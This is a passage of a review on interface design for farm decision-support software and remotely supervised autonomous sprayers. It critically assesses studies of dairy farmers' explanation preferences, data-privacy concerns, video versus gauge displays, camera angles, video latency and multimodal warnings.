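Herd software already gives dairy farmers advice that they can accept or reject, so they have had to choose among reasons for it, whereas the sprayer operators chose among readings. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, asked 40 German dairy farmers how much explanation they wanted with such advice. The 28 men and 12 women were aged 22 to 67, and 34 of them kept between 31 and 150 cows. Only three described themselves as less confident with digital systems, so the sample contains very few people who lack digital skill. Eight of the farmers also discussed their answers in interviews of 10 to 25 minutes.

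The online survey presented three situations, which Girmay, in *User-Centered Explainable AI for Decision Support Systems in Dairy Farming*, sets out in more detail:

- Feeding: the software advises 10% more protein and 5% less fibre to improve the milk.
- Breeding: the software detects from activity data that cow 23 is in heat, meaning ready for insemination, and recommends inseminating her.
- Health: the software concludes from sensor data, such as body temperature and the number of body cells in the milk, that cow 23 probably has mastitis, an udder infection.

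For each situation, the farmers picked one of five explanations, which appeared in random order. In paraphrase, and arranged from least to most detail, the explanations for the cow in heat were:

1. This cow is in heat.
2. The way she is moving suggests heat.
3. She has walked more over the past 24 hours.
4. She has walked more over the past 24 hours, which points to restlessness and fits the known pattern of heat.
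5. Her activity is 40% above normal and she is lying down less, both strong signs of heat.

This is a good way to ask, because the farmers could compare real sentences rather than guess what "high detail" meant. But the steps between explanations are uneven, since the fourth adds reasoning and the fifth adds measurements. A new farm worker might learn more from the reasoning, while a herd manager who knows the signs of heat might only need the numbers. None of the five includes how often such alerts are wrong, which a farmer would need to know before paying for an insemination.

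Girmay and colleagues then sorted the farmers with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers used five groups, based on two standard checks, and created a persona for each, a fictional typical member of the group.

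| Group | Farmers | Typical member | Explanation of advice | Explanation of data handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree Power-User | 5 (12.5%) | Aged 29, 90 cows, uses digital systems daily | Detailed | Little |
| Detail-Oriented Privacy-Skeptic | 10 (25%) | Aged 39, 50 cows, almost daily use | Detailed | Full |
| Minimalist | 7 (17.5%) | Aged 35, 50 cows, uses them several times a month | Little, more on request | Little |
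| Pragmatist | 8 (20%) | Aged 44, 110 cows, uses them several times a week | Moderate, enough to act on | Basic |
| Selective Privacy-Skeptic | 10 (25%) | Aged 62, 70 cows, weekly use | Moderate for breeding and health, none for feeding | Full |

The groups are best read as a reminder that farmers differ. K-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests, even when people's answers vary gradually without clear divisions, and the smallest group here has five members. The groups' ages are also illustrative, since they average almost 44 when weighted by group size, whereas the 40 farmers averaged 39.

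The most useful group for a designer may be the Selective Privacy-Skeptics. Their typical member, a farmer with 20 years of experience, wants no explanation of feeding because he knows his routine thoroughly, but wants reasons for advice on breeding and health, where he is less sure of himself. Because his need for explanation depends on how well he knows the task, a separate setting for each kind of advice would suit him better than a single "beginner or expert" setting for the whole system.

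### Which farmers wanted more detail

Girmay and colleagues also looked for links between the farmers' preferences and eight traits: age, gender, farm size, education, years in dairy farming, confidence with digital systems, and how often and for how many years the farmers had used such systems. There were six preferences, one for advice and one for data handling in each of the three situations, which makes 48 comparisons. The researchers counted a link as significant at p < 0.05, meaning that a link at least that strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if the trait made no difference. Chance alone would therefore produce about 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 significant links.

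They found seven links. That is more than chance would usually produce, so some are probably real, but two or three may be due to chance, and there is no way to tell which. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would accept only p-values below about 0.001. The lowest of the seven is 0.003, so none would pass. The seven are also less independent than they look, because five concern the explanation of feeding advice and the other two concern data handling in breeding.

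Girmay and colleagues also report the age result inconsistently. In the paper's table, the correlation between age and the wish for detail on feeding is −0.340, which means that older farmers wanted less. In the text, they write that older farmers wanted more, and Girmay repeats this in the later slides. The wording is more likely to be wrong than the sign. The table also has a negative correlation, −0.451, between digital confidence and the wish for detail on feeding, and the researchers interpret that one as "less". The group whose typical member is 62 also wanted no feeding explanations at all, which fits the table. Only the original data, which the researchers cannot release, would settle the question.

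The results on digital skill are also mixed. Farmers who were more confident with digital systems wanted less detail on feeding, while those who used such systems more often, or had used them for longer, wanted more. If these links are real, a designer should not assume that someone who is uneasy with computers wants the shortest message. Such a person may want more explanation because they are unsure whether to believe the software. Only three of the farmers were less confident, which is far too few to settle the question.

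### Who sees the data

Half of the dairy farmers were in the two groups that wanted a full account of where their data goes and who processes it. The older of the two worried mostly about unauthorised access. More confident farmers asked for more detail on data handling in breeding, although this link is one of the seven uncertain ones, so wanting this information does not seem to be a sign of inexperience.

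The question was less clear than the one about cows. Its five answers ranged from general trust in providers to a need for detailed explanations, so they combined how much a farmer trusts a company with how much the farmer wants to read. A farmer who distrusted the company but didn't want to study its data policy had no suitable answer.

British fruit growers have similar concerns. Rose and Bhattacharya (2022) combined a survey of growers with interviews in *Adoption of autonomous robots in the soft fruit sector*. The growers were generally optimistic about robots, though not necessarily in the short term. Cost and infrastructure were the main obstacles, but data ownership, cybersecurity, skills and trust also affected whether growers would adopt them.

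Machinery makers are less worried about data. For *Autonomous Field Robots in Agriculture*, Rübcke von Veltheim, Clausen and Heise (2020) interviewed experts from seven established manufacturers and two start-ups in Germany. Several experts distinguished data about the machine from data about the farm, and several said that farmers already share data when they see a benefit. The possible conflicts they named were farmers losing control of data in a cloud service and outsiders gaining access to the machines. The researchers found that data issues had no recognisable influence on whether farmers would accept field robots.

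That finding is weak evidence about farmers, because companies that collect the data chose the people who spoke. One expert thought many farmers were not yet aware of the issue. Even so, the manufacturers and the dairy farmers may both be right, because a farmer can buy a machine for its savings, dislike what happens to the data and still want a plain account of it.

Fears about data ownership and unauthorised access call for different information in the interface. A farmer who worries about ownership needs a page that lists what data leaves the farm, who receives it and why, along with any legal rights the farmer has over it. This page can sit in the settings, since nobody needs it while dealing with a problem such as a boom dragging on the ground. Unauthorised access is more urgent. If someone else can send the machine commands, the main screen should show who sent the last one.

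### What people will give up for simplicity

When a survey asks respondents to tick the readings they would find useful, they can tick one more without giving up another. A discrete-choice experiment instead asks people to choose between complete products that differ in several features at once, so their choices show which features they would give up to get others.

The University of Vermont summarises such an experiment, which Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues ran with more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America. The advisers chose between AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they required and who owned that data. They preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over extremely accurate tools that required extensive data collection on the farm. The tool's cost and who controlled the data were among the strongest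 influences on their choices. The advisers also liked being able to adjust a tool to local conditions, edit its recommendations and check them in the field.

Many farmers make decisions with a trusted consultant, as Science Societies' *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* points out, so advisers' views matter even though advisers are professionals and few will ever supervise a weeding robot. Farmers seem to have similar priorities. In focus groups for *Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, a study in the US Midwest, the top three features were ease of use, data ownership and a higher net return per acre. In the choice experiment that followed, 104 farmers differed in how much they valued the features of a pest-detection app.

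The German machinery experts also stressed ease of use. One said that a robot that constantly calls for help would not last long, and another that a machine only its own engineer can operate is no solution. A third imagined a farmer who tells a voice assistant to send the robot to a field and then wants only a report. Yet one expert warned that farmers may be disappointed if they feel they are no longer in charge. These wishes conflict because a single spoken command leaves the operator nothing to check or edit. A tool could satisfy both by planning the job from one command and letting operators see and change the plan if they want to.

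Good performance figures may not be enough to persuade people. In *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungi. Each farmer compared a human adviser with an AI tool three times and stated how much they would pay for advice from each. Farmers were given past success rates of 85%, 90% or 95% for both and told that everything else was the same.

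Farmers who were more anxious about AI offered less for the tool relative to the adviser, even at equal success rates. In these preliminary results, the effect on payment is clear, but it is less certain whether anxiety also reduces the intention to use such a tool, because the range of plausible effects reaches zero. The study concerned advice, so its findings may not apply to a machine that the farmer can watch at work. It suggests that a success rate on the screen will not reassure everyone, but Massfeller and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would do better.

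### The people missing from the samples

These studies mostly describe owners, managers and professionals. Only about 11 of the 61 Canadian respondents were neither farm owners nor spraying contractors, and that group included agricultural educators as well as hired workers. Girmay and colleagues recruited through farmer associations and personal contacts, and their questionnaire was in German, so a migrant milker with little German could not have answered it. Three of their farmers kept 30 cows or fewer. The samples therefore include some people who are new to machinery and a few who are uneasy with digital systems, but almost certainly nobody who struggles with the language of the interface.

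In *Responsible development of autonomous robotics in agriculture*, Rose, Lyon and colleagues argue that developers should involve farm workers and small farmers, but that this is difficult because managers have power over workers and many migrant workers face a language barrier. Trained facilitators would have to handle both problems carefully. The University of Ottawa's announcement of a seminar by Rose, *Autonomous Robot Highways in the Soft Fruit Sector*, raises the practicality and ethics of fieldwork with farm workers as open questions. Rose and colleagues cite a study that asked fruit pickers about robots, but the questions were about job security. Pickers who think a robot may replace them are unlikely to give a frank opinion of its screen while their manager is nearby.

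Farm owners cannot simply answer for workers. An owner has reason to care about cost and data, while someone picking strawberries in the next row needs to know whether the robot has detected them. According to the panel discussion in the University of Reading's *Barriers to adoption of autonomous robots in the soft fruit sector* (2022), workers will remain on fruit farms and will need new skills to work beside robots. Most of the German machinery experts expect operators to become less qualified over time. One noted that a farmer who hires a contractor need not care how easy the robot is to use, but the contractor's employee would.

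### Preference and understanding

Girmay asked the dairy farmers which explanation had the right level of detail for them to trust the software, not which would help them judge whether the software was right. Suppose cow 23 is walking 40% more because the herd moved to a new pasture yesterday. The explanation with the numbers looks the most convincing, and a farmer who takes the figure as proof that she is in heat may inseminate her when she is not. "She has walked more over the past 24 hours" might be enough to remind the same farmer of the move.

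People also don't always judge their own understanding accurately, as one of the transparency experiments showed. A farmer could therefore choose an explanation because it feels complete, even if they would learn more from another.

Likewise, the Canadian respondents could hardly have known in 2016 what information they would miss after two hours away from an autonomous sprayer. Many of the readings they wanted, such as engine temperature and oil pressure, were ones they already had in the cab.

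To find out which wording helps, researchers could give farmers a series of alerts that a cow is in heat, some of them false, along with ordinary facts about the day, such as a change of pasture. For each of the five explanations, they would count how many false alerts farmers caught and how many real ones they dismissed. Including newly hired milkers would show whether the best wording for an experienced farmer also works for someone who has never seen a cow in heat.

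## Experiments on gauges, maps and live video

Most of the farmers and designers whom Edet consulted wanted live video of the sprayer. Two master's students at the University of Manitoba tested whether video helps, eight years apart but with the same models of lawn tractor and sprayer. Each staged faults and compared how many of them people caught with and without video on the screen. People did worse with video in the first experiment and better in the second.

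### Four cameras beside a screen of gauges

For *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, Panfilov (2017) built a simulator with two monitors. The left monitor showed four recorded videos at once: the whole sprayer from the tractor, the view ahead from the end of the boom, and a close view of the nozzles on each side. The right monitor showed a diagram of the field with the tractor's position, a row of nozzle icons, and gauges like those in a cab. Most gauges had a needle, a white zone for normal readings and one or two red zones.

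Seventeen people aged 19 to 40 took part. Five had farming experience, and two of those had operated a sprayer. After four practice runs, each person did 24 runs of about two minutes in random order, half with both screens and half with the gauges alone. Each run contained five or six faults, which participants marked on paper forms as they noticed them. Missed faults and false reports both counted as errors.

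Participants scored 93.3% with the gauges alone and 84.2% when the video ran beside the gauges, a statistically significant difference. The size of the drop depended on how the gauges showed the fault.

| Where the fault appeared | Gauges alone | Gauges and video |
|---|---|---|
| Small gauges: fuel, engine temperature, pump pressure, tank level | 84.9% | 71.9% |
| Gauge for straying from the path | 92.9% | 83.5% |
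| Large gauges: speed, engine speed, application rate, boom height | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Nozzle icons | 97.1% | 96.1% |

The video seems to have distracted people. When a nozzle was blocked, its icon changed from a green circle to a red square, which people can notice out of the corner of an eye. But they have to look at a fuel gauge to see its needle moving slowly into the red, and people with four videos on the next monitor looked less often.

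Panfilov also staged faults that appeared only on the video, to imitate a broken sensor. Participants found 14.7% of these, including 35.3% of the clogged nozzles and 27% of the wrong speeds, but only 2.7% of the wrong boom heights and none of the deviations from the path. One participant said that speed, path and boom height were hard to judge because the cameras were moving. The 84.2% probably excludes these video-only faults, because it is almost exactly the average of the scores for faults shown only on gauges (78.6%) and faults shown on both screens (90.0%). The video therefore lowered scores even on faults that the gauges displayed correctly.

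Eye tracking showed that people at first divided their time about equally between the screens, but by the last runs they spent almost 70% of it on the gauges. Their looks at the gauges lengthened to five to seven seconds, while their looks at the video, mostly at the nozzles, shortened to one or two. They had apparently learned which screen was more useful. But people who watched the gauges more did not score noticeably better than the others, so designers have no reason to treat the 70% as a target.

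All 17 participants still wanted video to be available, 14 of them on demand and three all the time. Fourteen said it had helped them detect faults, although the group as a whole had done worse with it. Their confidence in what the gauges showed was slightly lower when the video was on (81% against 87%), but Panfilov suspects many people used the confidence scale to rate how hard the task was.

### Two views of the boom

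Nunoo tested something narrower, the effect of adding video of the boom. Both versions of the screen had indicators and a video of the field ahead, so nobody worked without video. One version added a monitor on each side to show the left and right halves of the boom.

The 20 participants, none of whom had farmed, received a five-minute introduction and then did one run of about ten minutes with each version. Each run contained eight faults of six possible kinds: low water or pesticide in the tank, low flow of either, a wrong boom height, and a clogged nozzle. An indicator turned from green to red when something was wrong. The participant clicked on the screen and chose the fault from a list.

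| | With boom video | Without boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 of 160 (94%) | 126 of 160 (79%) |
| Mean response time | 3.00 seconds | 2.86 seconds |
| SUS score, by Nunoo's conversion | 80 | 64 |

Responses with video were on average about a seventh of a second slower, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.408). Nunoo concludes that video led to "more accurate and faster responses", but the results support only "more accurate".

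The usability scores of 80 and 64 need a small correction because of the unusual conversion. They correspond to mean ratings of 4.0 and 3.2 out of 5. If Nunoo reversed the ratings of the critical statements before converting them, the standard formula would give 75 and 55. The version with boom video would still be above the average of 68, and the version without it well below.

All participants preferred the version with video, and 75% wanted to receive the video on demand. Video raised the group's score, and 75% said it improved their understanding of the machine. The other 25% said it made their understanding worse, which is a reason to let people switch it off.

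### How much weight the 94% can bear

The main statistical problem is that Nunoo's test treats the 320 answers as if they came from 320 different people, but 20 people gave 16 answers each. They made 34 errors without boom video and 10 with it, a difference of 24. If that difference was spread evenly, nearly everyone got about one more fault right with video, and the evidence is strong. But three people who misunderstood the plain screen and got all eight faults wrong could also produce the whole difference, and then the result would be little evidence about the other 17. The test cannot distinguish these cases. A better analysis would calculate each person's improvement and test whether the 20 improvements are reliably above zero.

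The usability comparison has a related flaw. Nunoo used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same people rated both versions. This is less worrying because the mistake may have made the test less likely to detect a difference.

It is also unclear how the video helped. A camera at nozzle height can show a clogged nozzle, a boom that is too high and perhaps a weak spray, but not the level in a tank. The accuracy comparison pools all six kinds of fault. If the improvement came from nozzle and boom height faults, people were probably using the video to confirm what the indicator showed. If they also improved on tank levels, something else must explain it, such as people staying more alert because they had something to watch.

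Nunoo acknowledges several further limits. The footage was recorded, so it never froze or arrived late. Participants had no other work to do, and ten minutes is too short to cause the fatigue of a long shift. The setting was a mown lawn, without a crop, dust or rough ground. Participants saw eight faults in ten minutes, whereas the operator of a reliable machine may wait hours for one. The experiment is fair evidence about whether beginners can identify a fault while they are watching, but not about whether they would keep watching for hours.

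### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments sound alike when reduced to "video against no video", but they differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | Panfilov | Nunoo |
|---|---|---|
| Video being tested | Four views sharing one monitor | Two views of the boom, each on its own monitor |
| Main signal of a fault | Usually a needle entering a red zone | An indicator turning red |
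| Pace | 5 or 6 faults in 2 minutes | 8 faults in 10 minutes |
| Practice | 4 practice runs, then 24 runs | 5-minute introduction, then 2 runs |
| Farming experience | 5 of 17 | None of 20 |
| A correct answer | Marking the fault on a paper form | Choosing the fault from a list |
| Score without the tested video | 93% | 79% |
| Score with it | 84% | 94% |

Pace probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Panfilov's participants faced a new fault about every 22 seconds and had to write each one down, so they could miss a needle whenever they looked at the video. Nunoo's participants had more than three times as long between faults, which gave them time to glance at the boom before answering.

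The two experiments also measured different things. In Panfilov's, the hard part was noticing the fault. In Nunoo's, people responded within about three seconds of the indicator turning red, so the hard part may have been working out what the red meant. Someone who has never seen a sprayer could well find "nozzle clogging" easier to recognise with a picture of a nozzle that isn't spraying. If so, video helps people understand a fault but does little to help them notice it.

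Practice may matter too. Panfilov's participants had many runs to learn the gauges and gradually used the video less, while Nunoo's participants saw each version once. The boom video raised the score of Nunoo's participants to roughly what Panfilov's practised participants achieved without video, so the video may mainly help people during their first minutes with an unfamiliar screen.

Farming experience is a weaker explanation. In Panfilov's experiment, participants without it scored slightly higher than those with it, but the difference was not significant, and only five participants had farming experience, which is too few to support a conclusion.

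These explanations are guesses, because many conditions changed at once. An experiment could test them separately by keeping the screen and the participants the same and varying only the pace and the size of the video.

Most participants wanted video on demand (82% of Panfilov's and 75% of Nunoo's), but neither student tested it. Both compared always-on video with no video. On-demand video should remove most of the distraction, but beginners may not know when to ask for it or which camera to choose. The screen could help by opening the matching camera view whenever an indicator turns red, so that operators notice the fault from the gauge and can use the video to help understand it.

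### What experienced operators see in a picture

Both experiments staged faults that sensors can detect, which gives gauges an advantage. A camera also records things the machine may have no sensor for. Edet and Mann showed ten clips of a large sprayer at work to 29 people with at least two years' experience as operators. They asked each person what they saw, how important it was, and whether live video or a graphic would show it better.

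| View | Rated highly important | Preferred live video | Preferred a graphic | What people mentioned most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half of the boom | 83% | 62% | 17% | Nozzles not plugged (38%), boom height (28%) |
| Ahead, from the cab | 79% | 55% | 21% | Too windy to spray (48%), keeping to the track (28%), turning at the field's end (28%) |
| Back of the sprayer | 41% | 24% | 31% | Nothing useful (31%), nozzle condition (28%) |
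| From a drone | 31% | 52% | 14% | Distance from boom to field edge (31%), location (28%), field condition (28%) |
| Field behind the sprayer | 31% | 41% | 3% | Spray drift (31%), nothing useful (31%) |

No more than 18% rated any of the other five views, such as the tank or the underside of the machine, as highly important. Designers can probably leave those cameras out, or at least keep them off the main screen.

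Almost half of the operators who watched an ordinary view of the field ahead commented that it was too windy to be spraying. Every gauge on the sprayer could read normal while the wind carried the herbicide into a neighbour's crop. Neither Panfilov nor Nunoo included wind among the faults, so their scores don't reflect video's ability to show it.

A beginner might get much less from the same picture. Edet and Mann did not include beginners, but their breakdown by experience suggests this. When describing the view ahead, operators with less than five years' experience typically mentioned turning, speed and the track, while those with more than 15 years mentioned turning, wind and obstacles. The groups were small and people described the clips freely, so some may have seen the wind without mentioning it. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a new employee will know from a video when to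 stop. They need a wind reading with a clear limit, although an experienced operator may need only the picture.

The drone view is the closest thing to a map in this study. Only 3% of the operators were used to such a view, but 82% of the others thought it would be useful. A map could show the sprayer's location and its distance from the edge of the field with far less data, though it would not show the condition of the crop and soil. There is little direct evidence on maps. Panfilov's participants had a field diagram in every run, so the experiment cannot show what effect the diagram had.

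Mann and colleagues also report that people tended to describe whatever took up most of the frame, whether that was the boom or the field. A designer's choice of camera position therefore affects what the operator is likely to notice.

### Where to point the camera

A forward camera that points too high shows mostly distant field. One that points too low shows a short strip of ground rushing down the screen. Earlier work at Manitoba expressed this as image velocity, the speed at which the picture scrolls:

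image velocity = height of the picture on the screen × speed of the machine ÷ length of ground in view

When a machine drives at 5 km/h, a video picture 200 millimetres high that covers 10 metres of ground scrolls at about 28 millimetres a second on average. If a camera angled more steeply downward covers only 4 metres, the picture scrolls at about 69 millimetres a second, and a stone or weed crosses it in less than three seconds.

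*The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (Folorunsho, 2021) compared nine camera views, combining three angles below the horizontal (20, 30 and 40 degrees) with three heights (1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres). An all-terrain vehicle carried the camera across bare soil at 5 km/h. Twenty-one students and five experienced sprayer operators watched all 36 pairs of views and chose the better view in each. They then watched the vehicle pass white frisbees painted with red or green shapes, and rated from 1 to 4 how difficult the frisbees were to detect and to interpret.

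| Camera angle | Difficulty of detecting | Difficulty of interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 degrees | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 40 degrees | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The three most popular views were also the three at 30 degrees. Folorunsho's conclusion reports no significant difference in difficulty between the angles, but the thesis's own analysis shows clear differences between all three. The conclusion also names 2 metres as the easiest height for detecting frisbees, although 1.5 metres had better ratings. Mann and colleagues describe the same study but give the heights as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The finding about angle looks sound, but the findings about height are too inconsistent to use.

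The participants rated difficulty, but nobody counted how many frisbees they missed. People don't always perform best with the setup they prefer. In the earlier Manitoba work, which Mann and colleagues summarise, people steering a tractor by camera preferred an angle of 20 degrees because they could see further ahead, but they steered most accurately at 30. Together, the two studies make 30 degrees a reasonable starting point.

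A camera 1.5 metres high and tilted down 30 degrees may not suit every machine. The centre of its picture falls 2.6 metres ahead, a distance the vehicle covers in almost two seconds at 5 km/h and in less than one at 12 km/h. The upper part of the picture reaches further, but a fast sprayer would probably need a higher camera or a flatter angle. The students and the experienced operators gave similar answers, although five operators are too few to rule out a difference.

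### When the operator has to drive

Video matters much more to someone who is steering. *HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer* (Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that people drove through a vineyard by remote control while spraying grape bunches. The robot was not autonomous by the definition used here, but an operator who takes over an autonomous machine may face the same task.

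The researchers tested eight interfaces, covering every combination of a computer screen or a head-mounted display, one camera view or several, and a keyboard or a game controller. Each of the 30 participants used all eight. The number and placement of the camera views mattered most for usability. The choice of keyboard or controller affected some of the measures, while the head-mounted display significantly affected only how much work people felt they were doing.

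Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues (2014), in *User interface considerations for telerobotics*, describe what is very probably the same trial and add that the participants included farmers and agricultural engineers. With extra views for finding the grapes and seeing to the sides, participants had fewer collisions and were better at identifying and spraying the grapes. This is one of the few outdoor display experiments with farmers that measured success by what the robot did rather than by questionnaire answers.

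The result is consistent with Panfilov's because the tasks differ. A driver has to keep finding the gap between the vines, which no gauge shows, while a supervisor mostly waits for a reading to leave its normal range. Panfilov draws a similar contrast with rescue robots, whose operators spend most of their time watching live video. An interface for an autonomous machine may therefore need to put indicators first while the machine works by itself, and show several large camera views when the operator takes the controls. The interface should switch automatically, because someone who has just taken over has no time to search for cameras in a menu.

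### When the picture arrives late

All the laboratory studies used recordings that played without interruption. When Mitchell Green and colleagues tested real connections with a riding mower, the video delay was usually less than 300 milliseconds but reached 86 seconds where mobile coverage was poor. Mann and colleagues summarise what affected the delay.

The team tested video at modest qualities, from 400 to 600 kilobits a second, and the delay grew with the quality. Where the mobile signal was strong, the mobile network was faster than a direct radio link, so the team recommends radio only where mobile coverage is poor. Trees beside one site may have interfered with the radio signal.

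A delay of 300 milliseconds is probably harmless for supervision. Nunoo's participants took about three seconds to respond, so the delay would add about a tenth to their response time. Mann and colleagues also cite a simulator for remote surgery, a far more delicate task, in which delays below 300 milliseconds had little effect on performance. But they list the effects of delay, and of varying delay, on people supervising farm machines as open questions.

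A long delay creates a different problem. Sensor readings need very little data, so they may arrive well before the video. The operator could see a red square for a blocked nozzle beside a picture of the same nozzle spraying normally a minute earlier. A beginner might trust the picture and dismiss the warning, where an experienced person might suspect a problem with the connection. Showing the video's age prominently ("picture 60 seconds old") would help, as would greying out the picture once it is too old to use.

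Data use is another argument for video on demand. Three streams at 600 kilobits a second each add up to about 8 gigabytes over a ten-hour day, and nobody would watch most of that video.

### The plot-sprayer screen, element by element

The screen for the Manitoba students' autonomous sprayer combines most of what this research covers. Its designers put the sprayer's indicators near the centre and the vehicle's at the far right. Readers can check each element against the experiments, although none tested this exact layout.

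| Element | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Start and emergency stop | The display experiments did not test stopping a machine |
| Notification bar | The coloured light gives urgency without reading, but the cause is only in the text |
| Middle video, of the view ahead | Experienced operators value it for wind and obstacles; about 30 degrees is a sensible first angle |
| Side videos, of the boom | Boom views helped Nunoo's beginners, but video distracted Panfilov's participants |
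| Boom drawing with nozzle symbols | Well supported for nozzles: people caught 96–97% of faults shown by similar icons |
| Tank levels | Small needle gauges were the easiest to miss, so the coloured bar should help |
| Application rate | Beginners also need to see the normal range |
| Vehicle and engine speed | People caught 91–98% of faults on large dials |
| Coverage map | Designers called it essential, but direct tests are lacking |
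| Weather | Useful for wind, if the screen marks the limit for spraying |

The boom drawing is the best part of the screen. It shows a fault where the operator would look for it on the real machine, and marks it with a change in both colour and shape. Nunoo's simulator did the same and added labels, so that people could still recognise a fault in glare or if they had trouble telling colours apart. A worker who reads little English could use the drawing after a short demonstration.

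The application rate is the weakest part for a beginner, who won't know whether the number is right. The designers could show it with a coloured bar like the tank's, with the target set for each job.

The three permanent videos are harder to judge. They suit someone at a large monitor in the farm office with little else to do. On a tablet at the edge of the field, they would leave little room for the indicators, and both groups of participants mostly wanted video only when they needed it. One compromise is to show the view ahead permanently, so people can see obstacles and the effects of wind, and to open a boom view when a nozzle or the boom height needs attention.

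Edet evaluated an interface from the same research programme and reports several strengths and some areas that needed further improvement. Adamides (2020), in *Heuristic Evaluation of the User Interface for a Semi-Autonomous Agricultural Robot Sprayer*, shows how to assess such a screen by inspecting it against a list of design rules, which cover matters such as visual design and recovery from errors. An inspection is cheap and can find a confusing button before farmers use the screen, but it cannot measure how many blocked nozzles a tired operator will miss.

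### More than one machine

Permanent video becomes less practical when one person supervises several machines. Three sprayers with this interface would produce nine videos, and Panfilov's participants already struggled with four. Mann and colleagues describe a peat moss harvesting system in which a team leader oversaw several driverless harvesters. The leader's screen showed readings from each harvester and a map of their positions and progress. Adding machines to this kind of display is much more practical than adding more videos.

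Panfilov cites tests of an orchard system in which one person supervised several tractors and productivity was about 30% higher than with manual driving. Much of the gain came from better routes, a steady speed and the absence of breaks, so the tests show the benefit of the machines more than that of the screen.

Nunoo suggests future work on augmented reality, which lays graphics over a view of the real scene. This might save operators from having to choose between watching the gauges and watching the video. For example, the software could draw a red square over a blocked nozzle in the boom video. The graphics would have to match the picture exactly, though. If the video were delayed or shaking, the square could land on the wrong nozzle, and a beginner would have little reason to doubt it.

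## Experiments on warnings by sight, sound and touch

Gauges and video only help an operator who is looking at the screen. Someone supervising a sprayer from the edge of a field may be mixing chemicals when a nozzle blocks, so the interface also needs to get their attention. Most of the farm research on this comes from the University of Manitoba, where two doctoral students tested warnings on simulated machines. A University of Illinois study adds spoken messages.

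### How to test a warning

The experimenters give people something else to do and then interrupt them. Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, seated participants in a tractor cab inside a laboratory, with one monitor above another. On the upper monitor they searched the internet for answers to questions about crops. On the lower one a simulated machine worked a field, and warnings came at random intervals. There are four things to measure:

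- **Eye movement.** Camera glasses record how long the eyes take to jump from the upper screen to the warning. A short delay suggests that the warning is easy to notice.
- **Button press.** The participant presses a button to confirm having noticed the warning.
- **Understanding.** The participant picks the machine's condition from a list.
- **Judged urgency.** The participant picks from a second list, which combines the fault with what to do about it and how soon.

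The first two measure perception, level 1 in Endsley's model of situation awareness. The third tests level 2, and Ezeagba uses the fourth for level 3.

Participants first had to pass a hearing test and confirm that they could see and feel the warnings. This screening makes the comparison between the senses fair, but it excludes some of the operators most likely to miss a warning, such as farmers who have lost hearing after decades of engine noise.

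### Seven warnings and a distracting game

Edet and Mann tested warnings by sight, sound and touch, alone and in every combination. According to Mann and colleagues, participants played a game on one screen while a simulated sprayer ran on another, and clicked "Alert Perceived" when they noticed a warning. They did this in quiet, with tractor noise, and with call centre noise, which stood in for the noise of a farm office.

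People noticed all seven warnings. They responded fastest to the visual-tactile warning, which combined an on-screen message with a vibration, whatever the background noise. The difference was statistically significant only with tractor noise, so the visual-tactile warning may have been fastest in the quiet and office conditions by chance. A vibration should also help most in tractor noise, because people don't have to hear it over the engine.

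Driving research also mostly supports warnings that combine senses. Mann and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers responded faster to combined warnings than to single ones. A third study they cite found no difference between a well-designed vibration and the same kind of warning with sound added, so adding a second sense may matter less when the first warning is good.

Edet and Mann also ran a quiet session without the game, in which participants only watched the sprayer. They responded faster to all seven warnings than when they played the game, and the difference was significant. But most of them also yawned, blinked a lot or shifted in their seats, which the researchers took as signs of boredom.

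The people who responded faster were already bored during a short laboratory session, so their advantage might well disappear over a full day of spraying. It makes more sense to design the warning for someone who is busy with something else than to rely on operators watching the screen.

Mann and colleagues caution that the game and the simulation may have been simpler than real supervision. The warnings also came far more often than they would on a reliable machine, so the experiment can't show how people respond after many false alarms or when a milking robot wakes them at night.

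### Sound or vibration beside the picture

Ezeagba's first experiment narrowed the choice to two pairs of warnings, visual-tactile and visual-auditory. The article *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compares them. Both pairs showed the same "ALERT!!!" on the screen, so the experiment in effect compared a sound with a vibration on the wrist. The 25 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and 14 had farming experience. Each tried both pairs in quiet (44 decibels) and with a recording of a combine harvester (78 decibels).

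| Average time to press the button | Visual-tactile | Visual-auditory |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2.46 seconds | 2.50 seconds |
| Tractor noise | 2.45 seconds | 2.49 seconds |

Ezeagba and colleagues report that the visual-tactile warning was significantly faster in quiet but not in noise, the reverse of Edet and Mann's result. This is hard to accept because the average gap was almost the same in both conditions, at 34 milliseconds in quiet and 36 in noise. The gap is also tiny. A sprayer travelling at 6 km/h moves about 6 centimetres in that time.

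The eye-movement results are more informative, although problems with the camera glasses left usable data for only 16 people. On average, they looked at the warning after 0.38 to 0.47 seconds, with no significant difference between sound and vibration or between quiet and noisy conditions. They took about two more seconds to press the button. Most of the response time therefore came after people had looked at the warning, and a louder sound or a stronger vibration would do little to shorten that part.

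Participants preferred the visual-tactile warning more clearly than their response times would suggest, with 76% recommending it and 24% recommending the visual-auditory one. Many found the sound hard to pick out from the background noise. Six people still preferred the sound because they found it less annoying than the vibration and more like an alert.

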